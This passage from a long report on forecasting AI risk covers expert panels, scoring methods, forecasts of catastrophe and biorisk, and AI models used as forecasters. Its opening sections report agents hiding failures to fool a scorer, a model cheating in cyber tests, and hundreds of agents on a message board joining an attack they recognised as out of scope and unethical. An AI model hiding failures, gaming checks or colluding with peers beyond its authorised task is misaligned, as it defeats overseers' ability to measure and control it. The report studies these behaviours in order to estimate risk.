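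Even the simplest bound on the failure rate is weaker when agents conceal failures. If testers notice only a share d of failures, seeing none in n trials limits the true rate to about 3/(nd) instead of 3/n. With 1,000 trials and a monitor that catches one failure in ten, the limit is about 3% instead of 0.3%. Testers can estimate d by planting known failures, but agents that learn to hide their actions better will lower d by an unknown amount. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in this case were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators.

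**Cooperation** is a deeper problem. The formula for aggregate risk multiplies the chances that each answer is safe, which is correct only if one answer has no effect on the others. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cyber tests, where it worked alone. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board quickly joined in. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models and tasks differed. But the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined partly to help their peers.

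Suppose a company runs 500 agents at a time. In 99% of runs, the agents never make contact and all behave well. In the other 1%, they find one another and 90% of them misbehave. Any one agent then has a 0.9% chance of misbehaving.

| | If agents were independent | With contact between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any agent misbehaves | 99% | 1% |
| Average number that misbehave | 4.5 | 4.5 |
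| Number in a run that goes wrong | Usually 2 to 8 | About 450 |

A forecaster who assumed independence would expect and prepare for minor incidents at a steady rate. The real danger would be a rare event about a hundred times as large, in which the agents might together accomplish things that no single agent could. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents on the message board reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

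The number of trials also shrinks, because agents that can influence one another do not count as separate trials. If testers run 1,000 agents in two groups of 500 and nothing goes wrong, they have only two independent results on whether a group will misbehave. The 95% limit on the chance of a group failure is then

1 − 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 78%

instead of 0.3%. Ruling out a 5% chance would take 59 groups, or 29,500 agents, and the result would apply only to groups of that size with similar tasks and tools. Testing each agent alone would be cheaper, but agents that never meet can't show what they would do together, however many of them the testers run.

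## Asking experts and experienced forecasters

For some questions, forecasters have too few results to fit any formula. Nobody has watched hundreds of large groups of AI agents at work, and there are no past cases to use in estimating how often a chatbot will help someone cause an epidemic. Researchers can still ask specialists, or people with a good record of predicting other things, and combine their answers.

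### How a panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited experts for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel from lists of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. It chose people for the lists using criteria such as citations and work on leading models, and fewer than one in ten of them took part. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

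People who accept such an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. Experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. The organisers correct for this by giving some answers more weight, which they found hardly changed the results. But weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. For example, company researchers who were too busy to answer may expect faster progress than colleagues who answered.

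Each monthly survey has five or six questions, with resolution criteria and past data. For a yes-or-no question, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile estimates. They also give their reasons. Experts earn about $167 per survey, and the organisers add prizes for accuracy and for good reasoning. The typical expert spends 44 minutes on a survey (about eight minutes per question), and the typical superforecaster spends 90 minutes.

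The organisers usually report the median answer, which a few extreme answers can't shift much. They also measure how much of the spread comes from each person's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement:

total variance = average of each person's variance + variance of their central forecasts

Suppose one expert forecasts a test score of 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and another forecasts 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The first term, the average of their variances, is (100 + 400)/2 = 250. The second term, the variance between their forecasts, is 100, so individual uncertainty accounts for 71% of the total and disagreement for the rest. Across the panel's first three surveys, the two sources contributed almost equally (49% and 51%), though the median alone doesn't show how large either one is.

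For rare catastrophes, the choice between mean and median can matter more than the choice of experts. If nine forecasters say 0.1% and a tenth says 20%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is 2.1%. The tenth forecast accounts for almost all of the mean but has no effect on the median, so the better choice depends on whether that forecaster noticed something important or misread the question.

Other panels let members influence one another. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which ranks the 24 risks discussed earlier, used three rounds. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts refined their forecasts in teams and competed for prizes for persuasive reasoning. Discussion can spread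 useful facts, but it can also make people agree without making them more accurate.

Organisers often ask for forecasts under several scenarios. The panel's slow scenario has AI as a capable assistant by 2030, and its rapid scenario has AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Comparing the answers shows how much a forecast varies with the pace of progress, but the pace may not be what causes the difference. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses face masks to illustrate this problem. Governments are more likely to require masks in a severe epidemic, so a forecaster could expect more deaths if masks become compulsory while believing that masks save lives. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may also have weaker regulation. The paper's remedy is to ask what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and nothing else changed.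 That works for a law, but it's hard to imagine ten years of AI progress with nothing else changing.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

Organisers can score a forecast about 2026 in January 2027, but most panelists won't live to see the answer to a question about 2100. For such distant questions, Karger and colleagues proposed rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. Organisers split experienced forecasters into two separate groups, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to research the question well and get it right should therefore give their honest best estimate.

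The scheme can also reward forecasters for putting in little effort. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three outcomes are stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that it leads to 500 million, they have to do it too.

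Forecasters may also hide what they believe. Suppose someone puts a risk at 10% but expects the other group's median to be 1%. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, they expect a penalty of 0.0081 for writing 10% and none for writing 1%. They have the same reason to ignore private information that the other group probably lacks. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams solve this problem. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. This argument works for an article in a foreign language, but not for an unreleased AI model that only one company's staff have seen, because no outsider has much chance of finding out about it.

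The main experiment, which randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, was encouraging. Those who tried to match superforecasters' predictions were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting actual outcomes, and more accurate than those with no incentive. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the people trying to match the superforecasters were predicting a separate team's answers rather than one another's. They may have assumed the superforecasters would be right, which would have made honesty the obvious strategy. Two equally skilled groups might behave differently. In an experiment with a related method, participants who played repeatedly soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, and people paid a flat fee were more honest.

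The 2022 tournament asked people for their own forecasts and for predictions of what other experts and superforecasters would say. The people who predicted others' answers best gave much lower estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting others put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

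Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Institute, allows that the people who understand both sides best may consider the risk low, but warns that superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. Their advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. Another, simpler explanation is that most people's guesses about others lean towards their own views. Most people in the tournament gave low estimates, so those with low estimates would guess best even if the true risk were 30%.

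### Forecasts of catastrophe

In the panel's ninth survey, from May to June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about a 31% chance of an event by 2035, though this is only a rough guide.

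Both the survey and the tournament defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows median estimates of the chance that AI causes one.

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel's experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
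| Panel's experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2022 and 2026 rows don't show a trend in expert opinion, because the experts were different people and only the 2026 estimates assume a particular pace of AI progress. In the 2026 estimates, the risk by 2030 is about 12 times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, and over the longer periods it is five times as high. Panelists explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The typical expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with about 30% in the slow one.

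The tournament's two groups disagreed even more about extinction. AI experts put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The experts' estimate was still about eight times higher after five months of discussion, with prizes for persuasion. Doubters argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and humans would fight back. The more worried participants noted that an AI might need to succeed only once, and listed many possible methods, from biological weapons to attacks on supply chains.

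Disagreement about whether advanced AI would arrive explained little of this gap. When participants in a follow-up survey assumed that human-level AI would exist by 2070, superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk rose from 0.225% to 1%, and experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, down from nine times. Despite this disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks.

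In 2022, superforecasters were far less worried than experts about catastrophe, but in 2026 they were slightly more likely than experts to expect a major harm event. These views are compatible, because someone who doubts that AI could kill 800 million people may still expect it to cause an expensive accident in a power grid.

### When the condition comes true

The question described earlier, about a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028, comes from a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) considered 13 scenarios in which AI had passed particular tests by early 2026. The Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' medians, and *AI and Biological Risk* gives the superforecasters'.

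| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI helps 10% of non-experts make influenza virus, and also helps with attack plans and with obtaining DNA | 2.3% | 3% |

A good result on a written test multiplied the experts' estimate by five and nearly doubled the superforecasters'. The superforecasters reacted much more strongly to practical success in a laboratory. The experts also thought safeguards would help a lot. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

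Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, before the study was published. The 1.5% estimate was conditional on AI reaching this level, so anyone who still held it should have raised their overall estimate to about 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that this didn't happen. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, so a government that had planned to act when the estimate passed 1% would not yet have acted. The two surveys asked different groups, so nobody has necessarily contradicted themselves, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result or may have expected better safeguards. But people may also overstate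 how much a test result would change their minds.

The same survey asked respondents to predict the results of an experiment by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks, 153 novices tried to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

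| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages correspond to about four or five people in each group, so the experiment can't rule out that AI helps somewhat. It does rule out a success rate near the forecast of 27%, since four successes among 77 people imply a true rate below about 13%. Superforecasters made the most accurate forecasts and virologists the least accurate, although the samples were too small to be confident in this ranking. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

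### The record by type of question

The laboratory forecasts were too high, but most forecasts of AI test scores have been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts, including those Todd made as a member of the panel, with what had happened by October 2026. The table combines that comparison with the Institute's results.

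| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Solving a famous open mathematics problem | 2054 (median of AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |
| Hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro | 14% in 2026 (panel's experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (panel's experts) | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
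| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The largest forecasting errors were in **mathematics**. Todd's 32% was higher than most panelists' forecasts. The panel's median expert expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. The median expert also saw a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected such a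 result to take about 29 years.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made the same error over a longer period. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

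**Programming and time horizons.** The LiveCodeBench Pro result looks like more than twice the forecast, but the set had only 15 problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post noted that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had together solved three. The panel's time-horizon forecast for the whole year had nearly come true before the survey closed on May 11. Todd had forecast six hours and in October considered that on track. Naam's conversion from a capability index, described earlier, gives 26.7 hours for September, so even Todd's forecast may turn out far too low.

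The organisers may be partly responsible for the panelists' low forecasts of AI's share of work. They told panelists that the share was about 2% in late 2024, but that estimate has since been revised, and its midpoint is now 4.1%. Panelists who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 therefore expected the share to double in about a year. If Todd's 5.7% is from the same series, the share grew by only about 40%, so these panelists overestimated the growth, and their forecasts were too low because the starting figure was too low.

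Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output, but some of their other forecasts were too high. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that participants had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of AI publications. In the 2022 tournament, people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

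**Which forecasters were most accurate** depends on the question. On AI capabilities, Todd rates the leaders of AI companies highest, though they were slightly too optimistic, followed by AI experts, with superforecasters and the public furthest behind. What the leaders predicted for six months ahead typically took six to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario also did well, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described, although its figure for the top company's revenue in September 2026, $38 billion a year, was far below Anthropic's roughly $65 billion. Company leaders have the advantage of having seen unreleased models. But their accuracy is harder to judge, because they gain from making AI sound impressive and Todd did not score them on a fixed list of questions.

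On the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have resolved, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much better than the public. But neither group beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. On AI benchmarks, assuming that nothing changes would have failed badly.

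### Why the forecasts of AI progress were too low

Todd blames a change of pace for many of the misses. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. This is a reasonable excuse for forecasts made in 2022 or early 2025, but a much weaker one for the panel's forecast of time horizons in spring 2026, when METR had already published evidence of the faster trend.

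That forecast can be checked against both trends. The Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists a starting point of 1.5 hours on April 20, which left 255 days until the end of the year. With the old doubling time of seven months (about 213 days) and the newer one of 129 days, the horizon would reach

1.5 × 2^(255/213) ≈ 3.4 hours

1.5 × 2^(255/129) ≈ 5.9 hours

The experts' median was 3.4 and the superforecasters' was 3.5, while Todd said 6. METR calculated both doubling times for 50% success, so the comparison is approximate, but the panel's forecast looks like a continuation of the old trend. Since 2025, experts who answered in both years had moved up by 0.20 on a ten-point scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, and superforecasters by 0.39.

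Todd's other explanation is that forecasters misread the shape of progress. On an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a small rise near the bottom can be an early sign of a large one. This mistake probably affected forecasts for hard tests that models had barely begun to solve, but it explains less of the miss on FrontierMath. The best score there rose from 19% in mid-2025, when the panel made its forecasts, to 40% at the end of that year. Extending that rise in a straight line gives about 72% for September 2026, and extending it along an S-curve gives about 76%. The actual score was 94%, so progress must have sped up as well.

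Superforecasters may also have relied on base rates from slower fields. They earned their reputations mostly on geopolitics and economics, where a forecaster who expects little to change in a year is usually right. This would explain why they did worse than experts at forecasting AI test results and better at forecasting the laboratory experiment. It doesn't explain why they expected too much from green hydrogen and carbon capture, since a general habit of expecting little change should have made those forecasts too low as well.

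The record may also contain less evidence than it seems to. If every pair of questions has correlation ρ, then n questions carry about as much information about a forecaster's average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four questions and a correlation of 0.7, that's about 1.3. All four AI questions in the 2022 tournament depended largely on how quickly language models improved, so one surprise could have produced all four misses.

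Early scorecards also make forecasts of dates look worse than they are, because an underestimate of progress can show up soon after the forecast, while an overestimate shows up only when the predicted date passes, often years later. If no AI solution to a famous mathematics problem had appeared by now, the forecast of 2054 would still be open, and nobody would count it as a success. Questions with a fixed date avoid this bias, and the tournament's benchmark forecasts for fixed dates were also too low. Forecasters therefore do seem to underestimate test scores, but early scorecards probably exaggerate by how much.

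The largest single cause of these misses was that the pace changed and panelists were slow to accept it. Correlation between questions mainly affects how confident anyone should be that the same error will continue. Todd forecast better after giving the new trend more weight and allowing for the S-curve, but that is only one person's experience.

### Whether accuracy carries over to danger

People who predict AI capabilities well would be more useful to safety researchers if they also predicted harm well. In the 2022 tournament, the participants with the most accurate short-term forecasts didn't agree about the risks by 2100, and the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. This wasn't a very sensitive test, because the resolved questions covered many subjects and participants differed little in skill. Still, it gives a government no reason to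 trust either the worried or the unworried side more.

The laboratory survey gave a similar result on a more relevant question. The 15 people who had predicted the experiment best put the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. But even among these 15, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range.

Politics may be harder still to forecast. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write out their reasoning, then agents, and he got the size of training runs about right. But the essay also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, which mostly didn't happen. *AI 2027* likewise predicted that China would bring its AI companies' work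 under central control by mid-2026, but the companies still compete with one another. Nardo chose these examples after the fact, so they illustrate a pattern but can't be used to measure it. A plausible explanation is that capabilities have followed fairly smooth trends, while forecasters have no similar trend to extrapolate for how voters will respond to an accident.

If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The experts' record on forecasting mathematics tests doesn't show whether that estimate is too high or too low.

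It is also unsafe to correct a forecast of harm by assuming that people always underestimate AI. Someone who had learned this from FrontierMath and doubled the 27% forecast for the laboratory experiment would have predicted 54%, when the answer was 5%. Passing a test is only one step towards causing harm, and forecasters can underestimate how well AI will do on tests while overestimating how easily the other steps follow.

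There is hardly any forecasting record for dangerous behaviour, since none of the panel's questions described earlier concerns it. Cotra's four wrong assumptions about the Hugging Face incident show that a specialist can be badly surprised, but one incident isn't enough to tell whether specialists usually expect too much misbehaviour or too little. The organisers could start building a record soon by asking the panel what cheating rate Gray Swan will report for OpenAI's next model, or in what share of audit transcripts Anthropic's next system card will link a model's choices to internal signs that it suspects a test. Both questions could resolve within months, and the organisers could then check whether the people who predict test scores well also predict behaviour well.

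## Using AI models as forecasters

Surveying a panel takes weeks, whereas an AI model can research a question and give a probability within minutes. The best AI forecasters now do about as well as superforecasters on ordinary questions about politics, the economy and sport. It is much less certain that they do as well on questions about dangerous AI.

Most AI forecasters are general models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, run inside a program that guides their research. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system started three subagents (extra copies of the model that each investigate part of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8, it gave a probability of 7%, with its reasons and 212 sources.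 One reason was that nobody routinely counts colds, so even if the rate halved, this would be hard to demonstrate. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same evidence.

Many systems make several forecasts and combine them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one from Cassi AI. It splits the question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, and filters out irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final probability. Combining forecasts reduces random variation but not the errors the forecasts share. Ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are worth only about 1.4 independent ones,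 by the formula given earlier for correlated questions.

### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A program generates dataset questions from templates and public data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from four forecasting sites, including Metaculus and Polymarket. All the questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Some earlier claims of parity lacked this protection. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that slightly beat the superforecasters' median, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111, but on questions that had already resolved. The system's developers acknowledged that some search results might have leaked the answers.

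*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported on an earlier version of the leaderboard, when superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs (p = 0.41), nor did that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). These results don't show that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because a significance test can easily miss a real difference in skill, as the simulation of a perfect forecaster showed.

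Good Judgment disputes the comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but several of its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they normally work in teams and revise their predictions. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

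Live competitions partly answer this objection. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup on August 20, 2026, including first place, against people who could update their forecasts. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he too has an interest in the result. Good Judgment notes that Metaculus's professional forecasters had won all of the site's quarterly contests against AI models by a large margin.

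The most important objection for safety is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August 11, 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system can therefore match superforecasters on these questions by staying close to the price. Questions about dangerous AI rarely have an active market to copy, and a market on human extinction could never pay the people who bet that it would happen.

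### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' forecasts of catastrophe on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and its project page describe the procedure, which runs weekly:

1. The organisers take the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one from each family. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.
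2. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation.
3. The questions cover periods from six months to the end of the century. Some ask about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, and others about total harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents or misaligned AI.
4. The dashboard reports each model's forecast and the unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two.
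5. Each model also forecasts the top score on the capability index in six months' time, then repeats its risk forecasts on the assumption that progress turns out faster or slower than that.

Questions about total harm have several severity thresholds, which an event can reach through deaths, illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates one death with $2.2 million in damage. These forecasts can't be compared with the expert panel's forecasts of major harm events, because the panel's questions used a much lower threshold for deaths.

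The questions about global catastrophe are similar enough to compare. The table shows median forecasts by the end of each year.

| Catastrophe | AIRO, September 2026 | Panel's experts, May to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

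The models forecast higher risk than the experts, especially after 2030. This may be partly because the models made their forecasts after the Hugging Face incident, while the experts made theirs before it. AIRO's figures imply a yearly risk from AI of about 0.3% between 2031 and 2050, and roughly half that in the rest of this decade and in the second half of the century.

For 2050, the four forecasts range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The middle two average 6% and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three models therefore roughly agree, and Opus 5 is well below them. The mean is 5.25%, so the choice between mean and median matters much less here than it can in a panel with one extreme member. But the group is small, the four models come from two companies and are closely related, and they may have drawn on many of the same sources, including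 the panel's own reports.

Changing the models can also move the median without any news. If the middle two forecasts were 5% and 7%, replacing Opus 5 with a model that forecast 7.5% would raise the median from 6% to 7.25%. The organisers could separate the effect of changing models from the effect of news by running the old and new groups side by side for a few weeks whenever they add a model.

The models' median forecast for the top score on the capability index in March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed the score would be at its own 75th percentile, its estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Multiplying the headline figure by 1.42 gives about 0.67%. The panel's experts reacted far more strongly to rapid progress, but they were imagining a different world in 2030, while the models were considering a somewhat better AI model in six months.

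No one can score these forecasts of catastrophe yet, so the case for trusting them rests largely on ForecastBench. Cassi's specialised system leads that benchmark, whereas AIRO uses general models with a search tool. In November 2026, Alexander (2026) estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models were about six months behind the specialised systems. A more serious problem is that ForecastBench mostly tests questions that resolve soon and have plenty of relevant data, which is hardly true of questions about a catastrophe by 2050.

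### Conditional and causal questions

AIRO's factor of 1.42 comes from conditional forecasts. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions in about late 2025, and the models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

Governments usually want a causal forecast, which is even harder because a policy and an outcome can share a cause, as in the example of face masks. One remedy Alexander describes is to forecast every combination of the relevant background conditions, then compare combinations that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. The method fails if the list of conditions leaves out an important common cause,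 such as a serious accident that both prompts an AI safety law and makes further accidents likely.

We see only one outcome in the real world, so nobody can check a causal forecast against what would have happened otherwise. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using simulated worlds. They run a simulation to a certain point, save it, and give models a written report on its state. They then run the simulation forward from that point 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event happens gives its true probability q, so they can score a forecast f by (f − q)², which doesn't depend on the luck of a single outcome.

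In a test of conditional forecasts, the 24 models predicted events in FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. Each model made a forecast, learned one true fact about what happened later, and forecast again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the second forecasts were no more accurate than the first.

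| Forecast after the new fact | Average squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| The models' | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Average from other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
| True original probability, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

The last row suggests that most of the models' error came from a poor starting forecast, not from how they used the fact. This matters for AIRO because multiplying a forecast by 1.42 helps little if the forecast is several times too high or too low.

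The causal test used a simulated epidemic. Lee and colleagues added one sentence to the report, saying a share of the population would receive a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. But epidemiologists have well-tested equations for how vaccines slow an epidemic. In the version without the vaccine, a standard set of equations applied to the report's numbers beat 17 of the 24 models. Nobody has comparable equations for how a safeguard reduces AI accidents, so the vaccine result is encouraging but weak evidence that models can forecast the effects of AI policy.

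### Rare events and broken trends

Models also overestimated the probability of rare events in a city simulator with random disasters. On 940 questions whose true probability was 5% or less, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less.

If AIRO's models share this bias, the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 could be far below their 6%. But dividing the 6% by a correction factor from the simulator would be a mistake, because the test makes the bias look larger than it is. Suppose the report gives no way to tell events with a 1% chance from events with a 9% chance, and the two are equally common. The right forecast for both is 5%, which looks five times too high on the 1% events, and those are the only ones the test counts as rare. The models in the test also answered 50 questions at a time, with little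 reasoning and no searches, whereas AIRO's models do their own research. AIRO's models can also clearly give very low probabilities, since their median for an AI catastrophe within 12 months is 0.01%.

**Broken trends.** Fast growth that suddenly stops causes a different error. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, showed models the rising part of 50 simulated epidemics and asked them to forecast five percentiles of later case numbers. More capable models did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. When growth was linear before a similar drop, more capable models did better (+0.61). Real data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles showed the same pattern as the simulated epidemics. For measles, more capable models forecast more accurately two weeks ahead (+0.64) but less accurately 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

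Merrill and colleagues attribute this to the upper percentiles. More capable models detect exponential growth and extend it further, so their forecasts are further off when it stops. Identifying that growth might stop didn't always prevent the error. When forecasting 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

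Yes-or-no questions can hide such errors. If the outcome y falls below a model's 90th percentile Q, the standard penalty for that percentile is

0.1 × (Q − y)

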